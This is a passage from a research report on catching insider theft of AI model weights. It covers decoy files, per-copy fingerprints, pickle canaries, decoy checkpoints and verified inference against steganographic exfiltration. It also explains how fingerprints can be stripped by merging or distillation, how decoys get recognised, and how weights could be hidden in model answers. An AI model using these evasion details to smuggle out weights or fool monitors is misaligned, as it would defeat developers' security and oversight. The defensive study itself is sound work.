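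Ben Salem ran separate experiments with people who owned the files and people who tried to steal them. In the experiment with owners, 52 computer science students, in four groups of 13, planted decoys on their own computers. The decoys imitated documents such as tax returns, medical records and credit card statements. Each student chose where to put them and gave them names meant to tempt a thief but be recognisable to the student. One student called a file TaxReturnSylvia.pdf because he knew nobody named Sylvia. For about a week, software on each computer recorded every time a person or program read, copied or compressed a decoy. Ben Salem excluded the first hour of records, when the students were still arranging the files.

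In the experiment with thieves, 40 other volunteers, in groups of ten, each spent 15 minutes at a laboratory computer that supposedly belonged to a colleague who had gone to lunch. They were told that they were short of money, that the colleague had won a promotion they deserved, and that they should find information they could profit from. The computer held more than 100,000 files, including at least 80 real ones with personal information useful to a thief. Ben Salem placed the decoys in locations that the 52 owners had commonly chosen.

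| Decoys on the computer | Accidental touches by 13 owners in about a week | Touches by 10 intruders in 15 minutes | Average time before an intruder's first touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 56 | 3.6 minutes |
| 20 | 6 | 71 | 1.2 minutes |
| 30 | 9 | 90 | 1.6 minutes |
| 40 | 24 | 96 | 1.3 minutes |

All 40 intruders touched at least one decoy within ten minutes, 17 of them in the first minute and 10 more in the second. If each intruder had had a one-in-ten chance of avoiding the decoys for that long, the chance of all 40 touching one would have been about 1.5%.

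In the thesis, Ben Salem recommends 20 decoys as the best compromise, because using more did not catch intruders any faster and caused more false alarms. That advice is for a single computer with one owner, and Ben Salem notes that a business computer holding trade secrets might need a different number.

#### Placement mattered more than numbers

The intruders touched decoys far more often than they would have by chance. With ten decoys among 100,000 files, a person opening files at random would have to open nearly 7,000 to have an even chance of hitting a decoy. Yet all ten intruders in the ten-decoy group hit at least one.

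The three decoys that intruders were most likely to open were all on the desktop, in folders named Important, Notes and Insurance. One was a set of medical test results, which the intruders opened more readily than payment receipts in less visible places, though it had little to do with their search for money. Ben Salem concludes that a decoy's position matters more than its subject. The intruders found about 88% of the decoys they touched by browsing folders and 12% with a search tool.

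A well-placed decoy could catch many intruders without causing false alarms. In one location, 28 intruders touched the decoy, but none of the owners who used that location touched theirs. Decoys in at least four other locations caused several false alarms and caught no intruders.

The two intruders who took longest to touch a decoy had a narrower idea of what they wanted. One was looking for traces of online banking and touched no decoy until the one in the web browser's list of favourites. The other guessed that the valuable files would be in the administrator's folders and touched only one decoy all session. The first faced 40 decoys and the second 30, so even a large number did little to speed up detection when the decoys were in the wrong places. An employee who knows where a model's weights are stored would have an even narrower target.

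The intruders may also have found the decoys more easily than they would on a company's drive. They were students from the same university department as the people whose choices determined where the decoys went, and may have looked in the same places because they organised their own computers in similar ways.

#### How often innocent people touched decoys

Some owners accidentally touched decoys they had planted and named themselves. Within a week, two of the 13 owners in the ten-decoy group (15%) had done so, as had more than half of those in the 40-decoy group. At the 15% rate, a company with 5,000 employees would log false alarms from about 750 of them in a week.

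With only 13 people in the group, the estimate is very uncertain. Two out of 13 is consistent with a true rate from about 2% to 45%. Employees might touch decoys less often on a remote part of a shared drive than in folders on their own laptops, but they would not know which files were fake.

Across all four groups, owners accidentally touched decoy files less than once a week on average, which Ben Salem calls "very encouraging". That rate may be encouraging for a laptop's owner, who can dismiss a false alarm immediately, but a company's security team would have to find out what each employee had been doing.

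False alarms also rose faster than the number of decoys, with four times as many decoys leading to twelve times as many accidental touches. One student made nine of the 24 touches in the group with the most decoys, but the other 12 students still averaged 1.25 each, about eight times the average in the ten-decoy group.

Accidental touches were especially common in some folders. Decoys in the Downloads folder had nine, eight of them by one student. Decoys in the My Music folder also set off many alarms, probably because media players scanned the folder for new songs. Even a student who knew which files were fake could not stop a program from opening them. Bowen, Ben Salem and colleagues had a similar problem in *Designing Host and Network Sensors to Mitigate the Insider Threat*. They planted 108 decoys among 2,000 ordinary PDF files, and an antivirus scan set off the alarms.

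Ben Salem also tested innocent people who used someone else's computer. Ten volunteers had to finish an urgent project on an absent colleague's machine because their own had broken down. Another ten had no particular reason to use the machine and could do as they liked. With 30 decoys on the computer, thieves touched decoys nine times on average, volunteers with the project 0.05 times, and volunteers without a task never. The 0.05 figure must be a mistake, since a single touch among ten people would give an average of 0.1, but thieves still touched decoys far more often than either group of volunteers.

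This suggests that someone who enters unfamiliar folders for a specific purpose will rarely touch a decoy. It is weaker evidence about innocent curiosity, because the volunteers with no task were free to leave the computer alone, and those who did could not have touched a decoy.

### Decoys combined with behaviour profiles

The Columbia researchers also tried to reduce false alarms by checking whether a person was searching the computer in an unusual way. Ben Salem's program learned how each of 18 people normally used their own computer. Every two minutes, it measured the number of automated searches, the number of files programs opened, and how much of the person's activity was moving through folders. It flagged every period with intruder activity, and 1.1% of the periods in which the owner was working normally.

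At that rate, the owner would set off about 13 false alarms in 40 hours of computer use, which contains 1,200 two-minute periods. Ben Salem then used decoys to check the program's alerts. An unusual search followed by a decoy touch was stronger evidence of theft than either event alone, while a decoy touch during normal work was more likely to be an accident. Combining the two signals lowered the false alarm rate to 0.77%.

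Later work at Columbia kept this combination. Voris, Jermyn and colleagues (2015), in *Fox in the trap*, placed decoys automatically instead of relying on each owner to do it. Voris, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Active authentication using file system decoys and user behavior modeling*, reported a study of 160 people. Their method could detect an intruder within 15 minutes with 95% accuracy and at most one false alarm per 40 hours of use. They also found that the decoys did not interfere with normal work.

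Slides by Allure Security Technology, a company with an exclusive licence to the university's patents on the method, report that the system detected 68% of intrusions with a false alarm rate of 1%, and 73% with a rate of 2%. The 95% figure is the chance of detecting an intruder at some point during a 15-minute session. These results are for profiles and decoys together, so they don't show how much the decoys contributed.

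One false alarm per person per working week would still be too many for a large company, since 5,000 staff could trigger 5,000 false alarms a week. The system might respond to an alarm by asking the user a security question, as Ben Salem proposes. An intruder using a stolen account would probably fail, and an innocent owner would lose only a few seconds. But a leaker working from their own account would also answer correctly.

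Behaviour profiles have the same limitation. They detect someone who does not search like the account's owner, so they may miss an employee who copies a familiar file during ordinary work.

### Can people recognise a fake?

If an employee has to believe a decoy is real before using or leaking it, the quality of the fake matters. *Behavioral study of users when interacting with active honeytokens* (2016) reports an experiment on whether users could tell automatically generated fake database records from genuine ones. It concludes that a program can produce honeytokens that users find difficult to distinguish from real data.

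Database records are fairly easy to fake, because they have a fixed form and few employees know every customer or patient, but source code is harder. Park and Stolfo, in *Software-based Decoy System for Insider Threats*, built a program that turns real Java software into a fake version by renaming variables and functions, reordering the code, inserting sections that do nothing, and inventing a version history. The fake software can also contain a beacon. For example, it may need a component from a monitored server to compile, so the server receives a request when a thief tries to build it.

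Park and Stolfo tested the method on 80 open-source projects, measuring similarity with a tool that teachers use to detect plagiarism. The fakes were less than 50% similar to the originals after one round of changes, and between 0% and 30% similar after three. Park and Stolfo expected a thief to take the fakes for normal code because standard measures of the software's complexity stayed about the same, but no programmers took part in the test. Low similarity means that a fake doesn't give away the original, but an engineer who works on the real software every day might still recognize it as fake.

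A false safety report might also convince an intruder who has never worked at the company. An employee, however, could ask whether anyone remembers running the evaluation, look for the test logs, or notice that the supposed author was on leave. The closer the employee is to the work, the more company records and colleagues' memories the decoy has to match.

### Telling people that decoys exist

An employer could announce that it uses decoys without saying where they are. This might deter some thieves but make others more careful. Researchers have found different effects in different groups.

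In another experiment in *Behavioral study of users when interacting with active honeytokens*, users learned in advance that the database contained honeytokens and that someone would monitor them for misuse. The researchers expected this to change users' behaviour, but it did not. If employees reacted the same way, announcing decoys would neither make them less effective nor deter anyone.

Professional attackers reacted more strongly. In *'It's Not Paranoia If They're Really After You'*, Reeves and Ashenden interviewed ten people with experience of offensive security, most of whom attack companies' networks to test their defences. A week before the interview, each received a map of a simulated company network with 972 users, computers and groups. An imaginary attacker already controlled ten of these and wanted to reach the group with full administrative powers. Each participant described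 the route they would take. The interviewer then told them that the network contained decoys and asked them to plan their route again.

Four of the ten could no longer give a specific route. The other six gave longer routes, averaging 7.7 steps instead of 6.7, though the difference could be due to chance in such a small group (p = 0.109). Some participants also changed their minds about particular targets. One had been pleased to find a default administrator account within reach, but after the warning considered avoiding it because it looked too tempting.

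There were no decoys in the network, so the participants were reacting only to the announcement. Reeves and Ashenden suggest that a company might benefit from saying it uses decoys even before it has planted any. However, they had no comparison group that planned a second route without hearing about decoys, so some participants might have chosen a longer route just because the interviewer asked them to think again. The participants also only described an attack and did not carry one out.

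An algorithm had selected the decoy locations that would intercept the most attacks. Six decoys would have intercepted every route participants described, both before and after the announcement. Five or fewer would have intercepted a smaller share of the later routes than of the earlier ones. A warning may therefore help attackers avoid sparsely placed decoys, but six pairs of routes are too few to establish this.

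Reeves and Ashenden compare their results with the Tularosa study, an earlier exercise by Ferguson-Walter and colleagues that also studied the effect of warning attackers about deception. Attackers who had not been warned assumed that everything on the network was real, while those who had been warned spent effort checking whether each thing they encountered was real and took unusual but real computers as confirmation that there were decoys. In one version, the researchers warned attackers even though the network contained no decoys. *Lessons Learned from SunDEW* (2020) also considers attackers who know about deception, using a hacking contest to test traps built into a web application.

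The difference between the database users and the professional attackers may come from their experience. Professional attackers try to avoid setting off alarms as part of their job, and several told Reeves and Ashenden that decoys would disrupt their usual methods. An employee tempted to look up a record may not think about detection in the same way. The difference in tasks also matters, since one group used a database while the other talked through a plan.

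Some of the professionals' reactions would not apply to insiders. One said they might give up and look for an easier target. A criminal who wants money can choose another company, but an employee who objects to one developer's safety decisions can't get the evidence elsewhere. Others said they would search LinkedIn to check whether a user account belonged to a real person. An employee could check more easily in the staff directory or by asking a colleague.

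### What applies to an AI laboratory

The Columbia results apply most directly to an outsider who has taken over a researcher's account. If the laboratory gives its researchers broad access, the intruder can reach many files but doesn't know which ones matter. A few decoys in prominent places would probably catch someone who browsed the folders, perhaps within minutes.

An AI developer might have to place its decoys differently, though. The volunteers at Columbia mostly looked through folders by hand. An intruder there might use a company-wide search or ask an AI assistant to find the latest checkpoint. A decoy would then have to appear near the top of the results, where innocent staff would find it too. The volunteers also had dozens of files that would satisfy them, while a thief who wants one model's weights can ignore almost everything else.

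These experiments give no detection rate for employees who leak from their own projects. Bowen and colleagues acknowledged in 2009 that they had no good way to test their decoys on these employees. Bowen, Ben Salem and colleagues wrote that they had not managed to get useful data on such employees in a university.

The owners in Ben Salem's experiment may be the best available comparison. Like an employee in their own project folder, they knew which files they wanted and touched decoys only by accident. A leaker who takes a familiar report might touch decoys about as often as innocent colleagues do. If the two rates are equal, the person who sets off an alarm is no more likely to be the leaker than anyone else in the group, however rare alarms are.

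Broad access also creates a group between these two. A safety researcher may be able to open every team's files but know only a few teams' folders well. The researcher would know the other folders little better than an intruder would, and might well open a decoy when searching them for damaging material.

Someone reading for legitimate reasons might also open a decoy. Researchers look at other teams' work to learn a method, check a result or avoid repeating an experiment. Ben Salem's volunteers with an urgent project are a poor model for this kind of reading, because they knew what they needed and had 15 minutes to finish. A developer would need to measure how often its own staff open decoys while reading widely before treating an opened decoy as a sign of theft.

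### Volunteers who were told to steal

Ben Salem defends role-play by citing Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which people followed an authority figure's instructions even against their own values. The volunteers seemed to take their parts seriously. In a later questionnaire, 80% of the thieves said the story had affected how they carried out the task, and 70% said they had behaved very differently from normal. One tried to hide the screen with his body. Many cleared their browser or command history, and others visited a news website between searches to look less suspicious.

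Milgram's result also shows a limit of the design. Because participants steal on a researcher's instructions, the experiments can show how thieves search, but not how many employees would steal, or which ones. Volunteers looking for bank details also lack the motives that might matter most at an AI developer, such as a belief that the company is hiding a danger.

The short sessions probably made the decoys look more effective. Volunteers had only 15 minutes before the colleague returned, so they had good reason to open anything that looked promising. Ben Salem chose the limit partly because researchers in a commercial setting had found that malicious users worked in frantic bursts of less than 15 minutes. The limit may be realistic for someone at a colleague's desk, but a recruited spy or a cautious employee could spread the same search over months and first check which files colleagues were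 using.

The volunteers also did not risk dismissal or prosecution if they were caught, though they knew that the researchers were recording them. Real employees might be more careful, which would lower the detection rate, or too frightened to think clearly, which might raise it. The studies do not show which effect would be larger. Ben Salem's intruders also knew nothing about the decoys, and the thesis excludes attackers who know that a system contains them.

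Recruiting more volunteers does not solve these problems. For *Behavioral analysis of insider threat*, Azaria, Richardson and colleagues recruited 795 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, compared with the 40 who played thieves for Ben Salem. But online workers have no long familiarity with an employer's files, no colleagues whose work they recognise and no career there to lose.

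Bowen used decoys in experiments with about 4,000 university students and staff, to educate them and measure the university's security. An AI developer could adapt this by asking a few of its own researchers to copy an agreed, harmless document from their project at any time over the next three months. The security team would not know who they were. The researchers' jobs would still be safe, but they would know the files and have time to be careful. The same trial could record how many of their colleagues touched decoys while doing ordinary work.

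## Laboratory tests: can leaked model weights be traced to a recipient?

A decoy works only if the thief touches it, but a model fingerprint is part of the model and is stolen with it. Yusuke Uchida and colleagues hid marks in the weights of image-recognition networks in 2017, and Yossi Adi and colleagues trained such networks to give secret responses in 2018. Most fingerprints for language models still use one of these two methods. Researchers developed them mainly to prove who owned a model, but in some tests in 2025 and 2026 they also tried to trace a leaked copy to its recipient.

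### A mark written into the weights

The simplest mark is a set of many tiny changes to the weights. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, use one to record when and where a copy originated. Their program encodes the time and the server's identity as a 128-bit message and adds error-correcting bits. It then picks weights at random from one layer and raises or lowers each slightly, in a pattern that depends on the message. An investigator who knows the positions and the pattern can look for the mark in a leaked copy.

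If R weights carry the mark and their values have a standard deviation of σ, each weight moves by 6σ/√R. With a million marked weights, that is only 0.6% of σ. But the movements add up to 6σ√R when summed in the right pattern, which is six times the random variation in such a sum.

Marking a layer takes a tenth of a second on one graphics chip once the weights are loaded. To help the mark last, Brown and colleagues use a batch of ordinary text to work out which direction further training would push the weights, and they keep the mark out of that direction.

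A mark can also change how the model processes a secret phrase. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) describes such a mark for models that contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of them. Each recipient has a code of 16 symbols, each with four possible values, and the owner keeps one secret phrase for each position in the code. When a prompt contains one of these phrases, the router sends the prompt's last token to one of four chosen experts, depending on the symbol at that position in the recipient's code.

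The researchers train 64 small sets of weight changes, one for each possible value at each position in the code. They mark a copy by adding the 16 sets that match the recipient's code, which requires no further training. An investigator who has the leaked weights can enter the secret phrases and see which experts respond, or can subtract the original weights from the leaked ones and work out which sets of changes the difference contains.

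### A secret prompt and its answer

If a thief offers a stolen model as an online service, investigators can send it prompts but can't see its weights. The owner can prepare for this by training the model to give unusual answers to certain prompts. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, do it in four steps:

1. A language model writes an ordinary-looking prompt of 16 tokens.
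2. The model that needs the fingerprint ranks the possible next tokens. The program skips the most likely ones, which together have about 80% of the probability, and picks one of the next three at random. If the prompt asks for a sandwich filling, it might pass over "cheese" and "ham" and choose "radish".
3. The owner trains the model until it prefers the chosen answer. To protect its other abilities, the training also includes ordinary text and repeatedly averages the new weights with the original ones.
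4. To check a suspect model, the owner sends it the prompts and counts the matching answers.

One match proves little, because an unrelated model may also suggest radishes. Nasery and colleagues assume that the random choices stay secret, so an unmarked model has at most a one-in-three chance of matching each answer. If the owner checks M prompts and claims the model only after more than m matches, the chance of a false claim is at most

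exp(−(2/M)(m − M/3)²)

If the owner checks 20 prompts and requires more than 12 matches, this limit is about 6%. If the owner checks 100 prompts and requires more than 60 matches, it is below one in a million. The owner therefore needs many pairs, especially since some will stop working after further training and others will become useless once the owner reveals them as evidence.

*From Bits to Beliefs* (Hong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses 192 everyday questions that each have two acceptable answers. The model's choice on each question supplies one bit of a coded signature. The model keeps its usual answer on about half of the questions, so the owner has to change only the rest. The 192 bits form 24 groups, and the owner can recover the signature even if eight of the groups are wrong.

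They also warn that someone who chooses the key after seeing a model's answers can relabel those answers to spell any signature. To prevent this, an owner has to register the signature and key with a timestamping service before releasing the model. A company that wants to trace leakers would need a similar record of who received which mark. Without one, an accused employee could argue that the company had made the mark match them after the fact.

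### A file that sends a signal when loaded

A model file can also raise an alarm by itself if its format can contain instructions. The older pickle format stores instructions for rebuilding a Python object, and these can include a call to any function. The computer runs the call as it loads the file.

NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* describes how to detect when someone loads a stolen model file. A security engineer registers a unique internet hostname with the canary service Thinkst and adds an instruction to the model file to look up that hostname. When someone loads the file, the model works normally, but the lookup reaches Thinkst and triggers an alert. If each copy contains a different hostname, the alert also shows which copy it came from.

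Newer formats such as safetensors hold only the numbers and a description of how to arrange them. They contain no instructions for the loading program to run, so the file can't send a signal. Developers prefer these formats because an attacker can use the instructions in a pickle file to install malware. NVIDIA also recommends the safer formats and presents its canary as an option for organisations that still support pickle. A company that returned to pickle to catch thieves would expose its own staff to malware, and a single pickle file in a folder of safetensors files might look like a trap.

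The alert can come long before a stolen model appears in public, but only if the thief loads the file on a computer that can reach the internet. NVIDIA gives no detection rate, and a thief may well test a valuable model on an isolated machine first.

### Proving ownership and identifying the leaker

A fingerprint that proves ownership can be the same in every copy of a model. If the model appears on a rival's website, the company can use the fingerprint to show that the model is its own, but not to tell which person with access leaked it. To identify the leaker, the company needs a different fingerprint in each copy. *ZK-Trace* (2026) treats proving ownership, identifying a recipient and surviving modification as separate capabilities, since a method can provide one without the others.

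*Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) surveys fingerprints that compare features a model already has, such as statistics of its weights or its characteristic answers. These methods need no change to the model, but they can't identify which recipient leaked a copy because identical copies have identical features.

How hard it is to mark every copy depends on what counts as a recipient. A developer might, for example, have 5,000 staff, run its model on 2,000 servers and have given the weights to 30 outside partners.

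| What gets its own mark | Marks needed | What a leaked copy shows |
|---|---|---|
| The company | 1 | The model belongs to the company |
| Each partner | 30 | Which partner received the copy |
| Each server | 2,000 | Which server held the copy |
| Each approved download | One per download | Which account requested the copy |

Leaks by partners are the easiest to trace because a developer can give each one its own marked copy. Such a leak happened in 2024, when a model that Mistral had shared with early customers appeared online. But most employees never receive their own copy. They use the model through shared servers or have permission to read one master file. Marking each server's copy would narrow a leak to one machine, but hundreds of engineers might have access to that machine.

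Creating the marks can also require a lot of training. In *Prompt2Fingerprint*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier methods need a separate training run for every new fingerprint, while a provider with many customers might need hundreds or thousands. They instead train a second network that writes the necessary weight changes in a single step from a text description. They tested 300 descriptions on models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. The 64 reusable sets of changes that Liu and colleagues train are also meant to avoid a separate training run for each fingerprint.

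A two-terabyte model would need four petabytes of storage if the company kept a separate version for each of 2,000 servers. The versions would also make maintenance harder, because engineers could no longer check every server's file against one checksum (a short code computed from a file's contents) or assume that two servers give the same answers.

A company can avoid storing the versions by keeping one master file and marking each copy as a server loads it. Marking is quick with Brown and colleagues' method, but the master file stays unmarked. Liu and colleagues assume that only the owner can access the original weights and the secret phrases. This is reasonable when a company licenses a model to customers, but less so for insiders, who work for the owner. A researcher on the training team may be able to copy the model before it is marked, and a security engineer who holds the marking keys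 could produce a copy with a colleague's mark.

Marking weights at download is probably the most practical way to trace copies obtained by staff. The company could require employees to obtain weights through one program, which would add a mark specific to the employee and record the request. The mark in a leaked copy would then identify an account, though an attacker could have stolen the employee's password. The rule would also have to cover the automated jobs that move weights between clusters, because an employee who could start such a job might otherwise get a copy without a personal mark.

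### How many copies a method can tell apart

Liu and colleagues ran the largest test of giving each copy of a model its own mark. Their 16-symbol code allows about 4.3 billion combinations. They assigned codes to pools of 100, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 imaginary licensees, built the marked copies and read the codes back. In ten trials they identified every copy, both from the routing and from the weights. The five models had between 7 and 30 billion weights.

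The researchers could identify copies almost as reliably without access to the weights. When the service revealed the probability of each possible first token, they recovered 239 of 240 complete codes. From text alone they recovered 234, using 128 prompts per copy. None of the five unmarked models gave a false match, but five models are too few to show that false matches are rare. Misreading a code is more dangerous than failing to read it, because the wrong code may belong to an innocent recipient.

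The marked models kept 96.9% of the originals' accuracy on tests of mathematics, programming, factual knowledge and reading. However, one model's mathematics score fell from 67.4% to 62.7% and another's reading score fell from 45.7% to 38.3%, while a few scores rose. A developer might accept a small loss in copies for outside partners, but one competing to have the best model would be reluctant to accept it on every server.

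Nasery and colleagues trained 24,576 pairs of secret prompts and answers into a model with eight billion weights without significantly lowering its benchmark scores. Earlier methods could add a few hundred at most before quality fell or the prompts became easy to spot. All 24,576 pairs were in one model, so the result doesn't mean that the method can distinguish 24,576 recipients.

Nasery and colleagues propose identifying recipients by giving each copy a random selection from a common pool of pairs. In a simulation with 2,048 copies, each copy received about 24% of the pool. At that rate, a pool of 2,048 pairs would put about 500 in each copy. If a copy leaked unchanged, its recipient would score about 500 matches, and an innocent recipient would score about 120 because their selections overlap. If further training destroyed 40% of the pairs at random, the scores would still be about 300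 and 73. In the simulation, the method almost always identified at least one of three recipients who combined their copies. But the company would have to train each of the 2,048 copies separately, which Liu and colleagues' method avoids.

### What survives changes to the model

A thief will often alter a stolen model for ordinary reasons, such as adapting it to a task or making it run on cheaper computers. Researchers have tested four common changes: fine-tuning, quantisation, merging and distillation.

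Liu and colleagues could still read at least 98% of the symbols in their codes after fine-tuning (further training on new data), and Brown and colleagues recovered their whole 128-bit message. Both tests were short, however. The first used 300 training steps with two examples each, and the second used 1.2 million tokens, about as much text as ten novels. The secret answers were less durable. When Nasery and colleagues inserted 1,024 pairs, 77% survived fine-tuning on a standard set of instructions, and when they inserted 8,192, just over 60% did.

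Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Most recent marks survive it well. *PathMark* (2026) reports that its ownership mark remained fully readable when the weights had four bits each, while a competing mark fell to 69%. *LineageMark* (2026) put four users' marks into one model with 1.3 billion weights. All four marks remained intact at eight bits and more than 90% readable at four bits. Liu and colleagues could identify copies from the weights even after some forms of two-bit quantisation, though the models no longer worked properly by then.

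Merging, which combines the weights of two models, does much more damage to fingerprints. *FPEdit* (2025) found no false matches, and almost all its fingerprints survived quantisation, but fewer survived merging as the unmarked model's share of the mixture grew. Hong and colleagues compared their own fingerprint with five older ones on three models. On one model, all five older fingerprints scored below 5% after merging. On another, one of the five still scored at least 99%, so success on one model is weak evidence of success on another. Their own fingerprint survived every merge, as well as fine-tuning and quantisation, and average accuracy on benchmarks fell by at most two percentage points. They tested a single owner's signature and did not try to tell recipients apart.

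Recipients can also average their marked copies together. Liu and colleagues counter this with a version of Tardos's tracing code. With 10,000 licensees and the standard 16-symbol code, they could identify every participant in groups of up to five. A code with 12 symbols, each with 16 possible values, raised the limit to 20 but needed 192 sets of weight changes instead of 64. When the evidence fitted several groups, they named nobody, which protects innocent recipients.

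These tests mostly measure what happens when someone alters a model without knowing the secrets behind the mark. A thief who studies the published method is harder to defend against. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) found that a determined holder of a stolen model could completely defeat eight of ten published fingerprints and mostly defeat the other two, while keeping the model useful. Brown and colleagues did not test deliberate removal of their mark.

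Distillation trains a new model on the old model's answers, so the new model contains none of the marked weights. Liu and colleagues assume that the thief can't afford large-scale distillation. That may be true of a small company, but not of a state or a large rival.

Some marks in a model's behaviour pass to a new model distilled from it. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) tested this with a fingerprint that appears in answers to mathematics questions. The new model gave 57 of 100 fingerprint answers when such questions made up 5% of the training data, 93 when they made up 80%, and none when they were absent. A thief who distilled only the stolen model's programming ability might therefore end up with a model that lacks this fingerprint, without having tried to remove it. In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu and Robey (2026) choose a model's words so that training on them leaves a detectable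 trace. They report stronger detection than earlier methods, with little loss of quality.

Looking for a general resemblance between the two models is less reliable, because a distilled copy may not resemble the company's model. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports that distilled models are easy to tell apart from their teacher models.

Even a clear match after distillation is poor evidence of an insider leak, because any customer who can send prompts to a model can train another model on its answers without having the weights. If a company found its fingerprint in a rival's model, it would have to establish that the rival had the weights before questioning its own engineers, since there might have been no theft.

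### Decoy checkpoints

A developer could also store decoys, such as false or weakened models, beside the real ones. NVIDIA proposes placing a model file with a hidden signal in a private repository that authorised users are unlikely to visit, but describes no trial with intruders or employees. *Let Them Steal* (2026) reviews traps for people who copy a model by sending it prompts rather than by taking its weights. Researchers do not appear to have published any test of how often thieves take decoy models or how often innocent staff open them.

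How believable the decoy has to be depends on when the alarm goes off. If the storage system raises an alarm as soon as anyone reads the file, random numbers may be enough, provided the file has a plausible name and the size and layout of a real checkpoint, which an insider can see without opening it. The decoy also needs a believable training log, evaluation results and a history of access by other staff. An engineer who knows that the last training run ended at step 400,000 will not be fooled by a checkpoint from step 450,000.

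A thief can spot a decoy made of random numbers by running it, because it produces nonsense. A cautious thief may do this on the company's own computers before attempting a long transfer. The alarm would already have sounded, but the thief would know about the trap and might leave or look for the real file. Using a working model as the decoy could delay that discovery. For example, the company could rename an older model and train it to identify itself as the new one. Someone who knew how the new model should perform might still recognize the decoy by asking it a few difficult test questions.

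A more convincing decoy also does the company more harm if someone steals it. A weakened copy of the newest model may reveal its design, and a thief might restore some of its ability with further training. An old model the company has already released would reveal almost nothing, but employees would probably recognise its answers.

*InferD* (2026) describes a similar problem in an imitation AI server designed to attract attackers. Its designers chose to imitate an AI service's responses rather than run a real model, which would have added cost and caused delays that attackers could measure. Attackers could also have manipulated a real model for their own purposes.

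A decoy checkpoint could also be a working model that gives wrong answers on the subjects a thief cares about most. *Fool's Gold* (2026) describes a similar technique, training an open model to give false information if someone removes its safety training. A thief could look for contradictions by asking the same question several times, and *Fool's Gold* tests its defence against such checks. The deception might waste the thief's time, but the company would not learn of the theft from it, since weights alone send nothing back.

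Innocent staff could open decoy checkpoints too. Evaluation programs often run on every checkpoint in a folder, and an AI agent that needs the latest model may choose the file with the highest number. If a researcher mistakes a working decoy for the real model, the company may also record safety results for a model it does not intend to release. Keeping decoys out of the folders used for evaluation would reduce this risk but make them less convincing.

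A developer could test decoy checkpoints the same way as decoy documents, by asking a few engineers who know the storage system to obtain a particular model without using the approved route.

### Stolen models that never surface

A fingerprint can identify a leaker only after investigators get access to the stolen model. Liu and colleagues expect owners to query a public service, obtain the weights through a court order or buy a copy on the grey market. These are realistic ways to pursue a company that sells access to a stolen model.

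Marks in model weights are much less useful against a state. An intelligence agency could run the model on an isolated network, use it to find software flaws or write code, and never let an outsider send it a prompt. The mark would remain in the weights, but no outsider could read it. A rival that used the model only inside its own offices would be almost as hard to catch. Finding no marked copies on the internet is therefore poor evidence that nobody has stolen the weights.

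By the time a leaked model surfaces, the thief may have had it for months. The fingerprint can help a company find the source and prevent another theft, but the company can't recover every copy. The marks may be more useful for deterrence than for detection if employees know about them and expect a stolen model to appear in public. They are less likely to deter a recruited spy who expects the model to stay inside a government laboratory.

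Monitoring outgoing traffic can detect a theft while it is still happening. Limiting how much data can leave a server slows the transfer, but a server that answers customers has to send out a lot of data. An attacker who controls it could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) proposes checking those answers on a separate, trusted server.

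A language model normally selects each token using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. The trusted server reruns the model with the same prompt and seed, and calculates how likely an honest server would have been to produce each token. An attacker who changes tokens to carry a hidden message will produce some that an honest server would almost never produce. Honest servers' results also differ slightly because of rounding, so the check has to allow some variation, and an attacker can still hide a little data within it.

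On a model with 30 billion weights, Rinberg and colleagues reduced the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5%, slowing the theft more than 200-fold. By their estimate, a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days to leak instead of about one, and by then a newer model might have replaced it. The paper gives the false-positive rate as below 1% in one place and as 0.01% in another, a hundredfold difference that would matter on a busy server.

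Verified inference works whether or not the stolen model ever appears in public, but it detects only weights smuggled out in the model's answers. It would miss an employee who copies a checkpoint from a research cluster or carries it out on a drive. An alert also identifies only the server, so investigators still have to find out who tampered with it. If a company also put a different fingerprint in each server's copy of the model, the trusted server would need to identify which copy it was checking. Otherwise it might flag the fingerprint's effects as an attempt to smuggle out the weights.

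## Field records: what planted canaries and baits have caught

Unlike experiments with volunteers, field records cover people with their own reasons to steal, but often the only account comes from whoever planted the canary. The largest recent record comes from Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company. Between July and November 2026, its researchers sent nearly two million prompts containing false secrets to widely used AI services and waited for someone to use the secrets.

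### False secrets in two million prompts

Many applications send prompts through a gateway such as OpenRouter, which passes them to an inference provider, a company that runs AI models for customers. Every company on the route can read the prompts. Customers can choose a setting called Zero Data Retention, under which the provider promises not to store them.

On 19 November, Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reported breaches at three providers and widespread disregard of that setting. HD Moore is Dragos's chief research officer and created Metasploit, a well-known tool for testing computer defences. Faisal (2026), in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*, reports that the honeytokens included passwords, web links, references to private code repositories and access keys for Amazon's cloud service (AWS). The AWS keys worked, but they opened empty accounts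 that logged all activity. Each secret went into one prompt to one provider, so Dragos could trace its use back to the prompt, model, gateway and privacy setting.

In the largest breach, attackers took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. They got about 200 AWS keys, or one for every 10,000 prompts in the study. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that the attackers tested some keys within hours, listed the storage attached to the accounts, searched the AWS services where companies keep passwords, and tried to create new users to keep access. They made tens of thousands of requests to AWS. Dragos planted one key on 21 October, and the attackers first used it the next day and were still using it three weeks later. Since the account was empty, they had probably automated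 the work or not recognised the trap.

None of the three providers knew about the thefts until Moore told them in November, though the earliest activity dated from mid-July.

#### Excluding other explanations

The keys were long and random, so an attacker couldn't have guessed one. Dragos had put each key in only one request, so nobody could have found it in an old document or a public code repository. Automated software could explain a visit to a planted link, but it is a poor explanation for someone searching an account for passwords and adding users.

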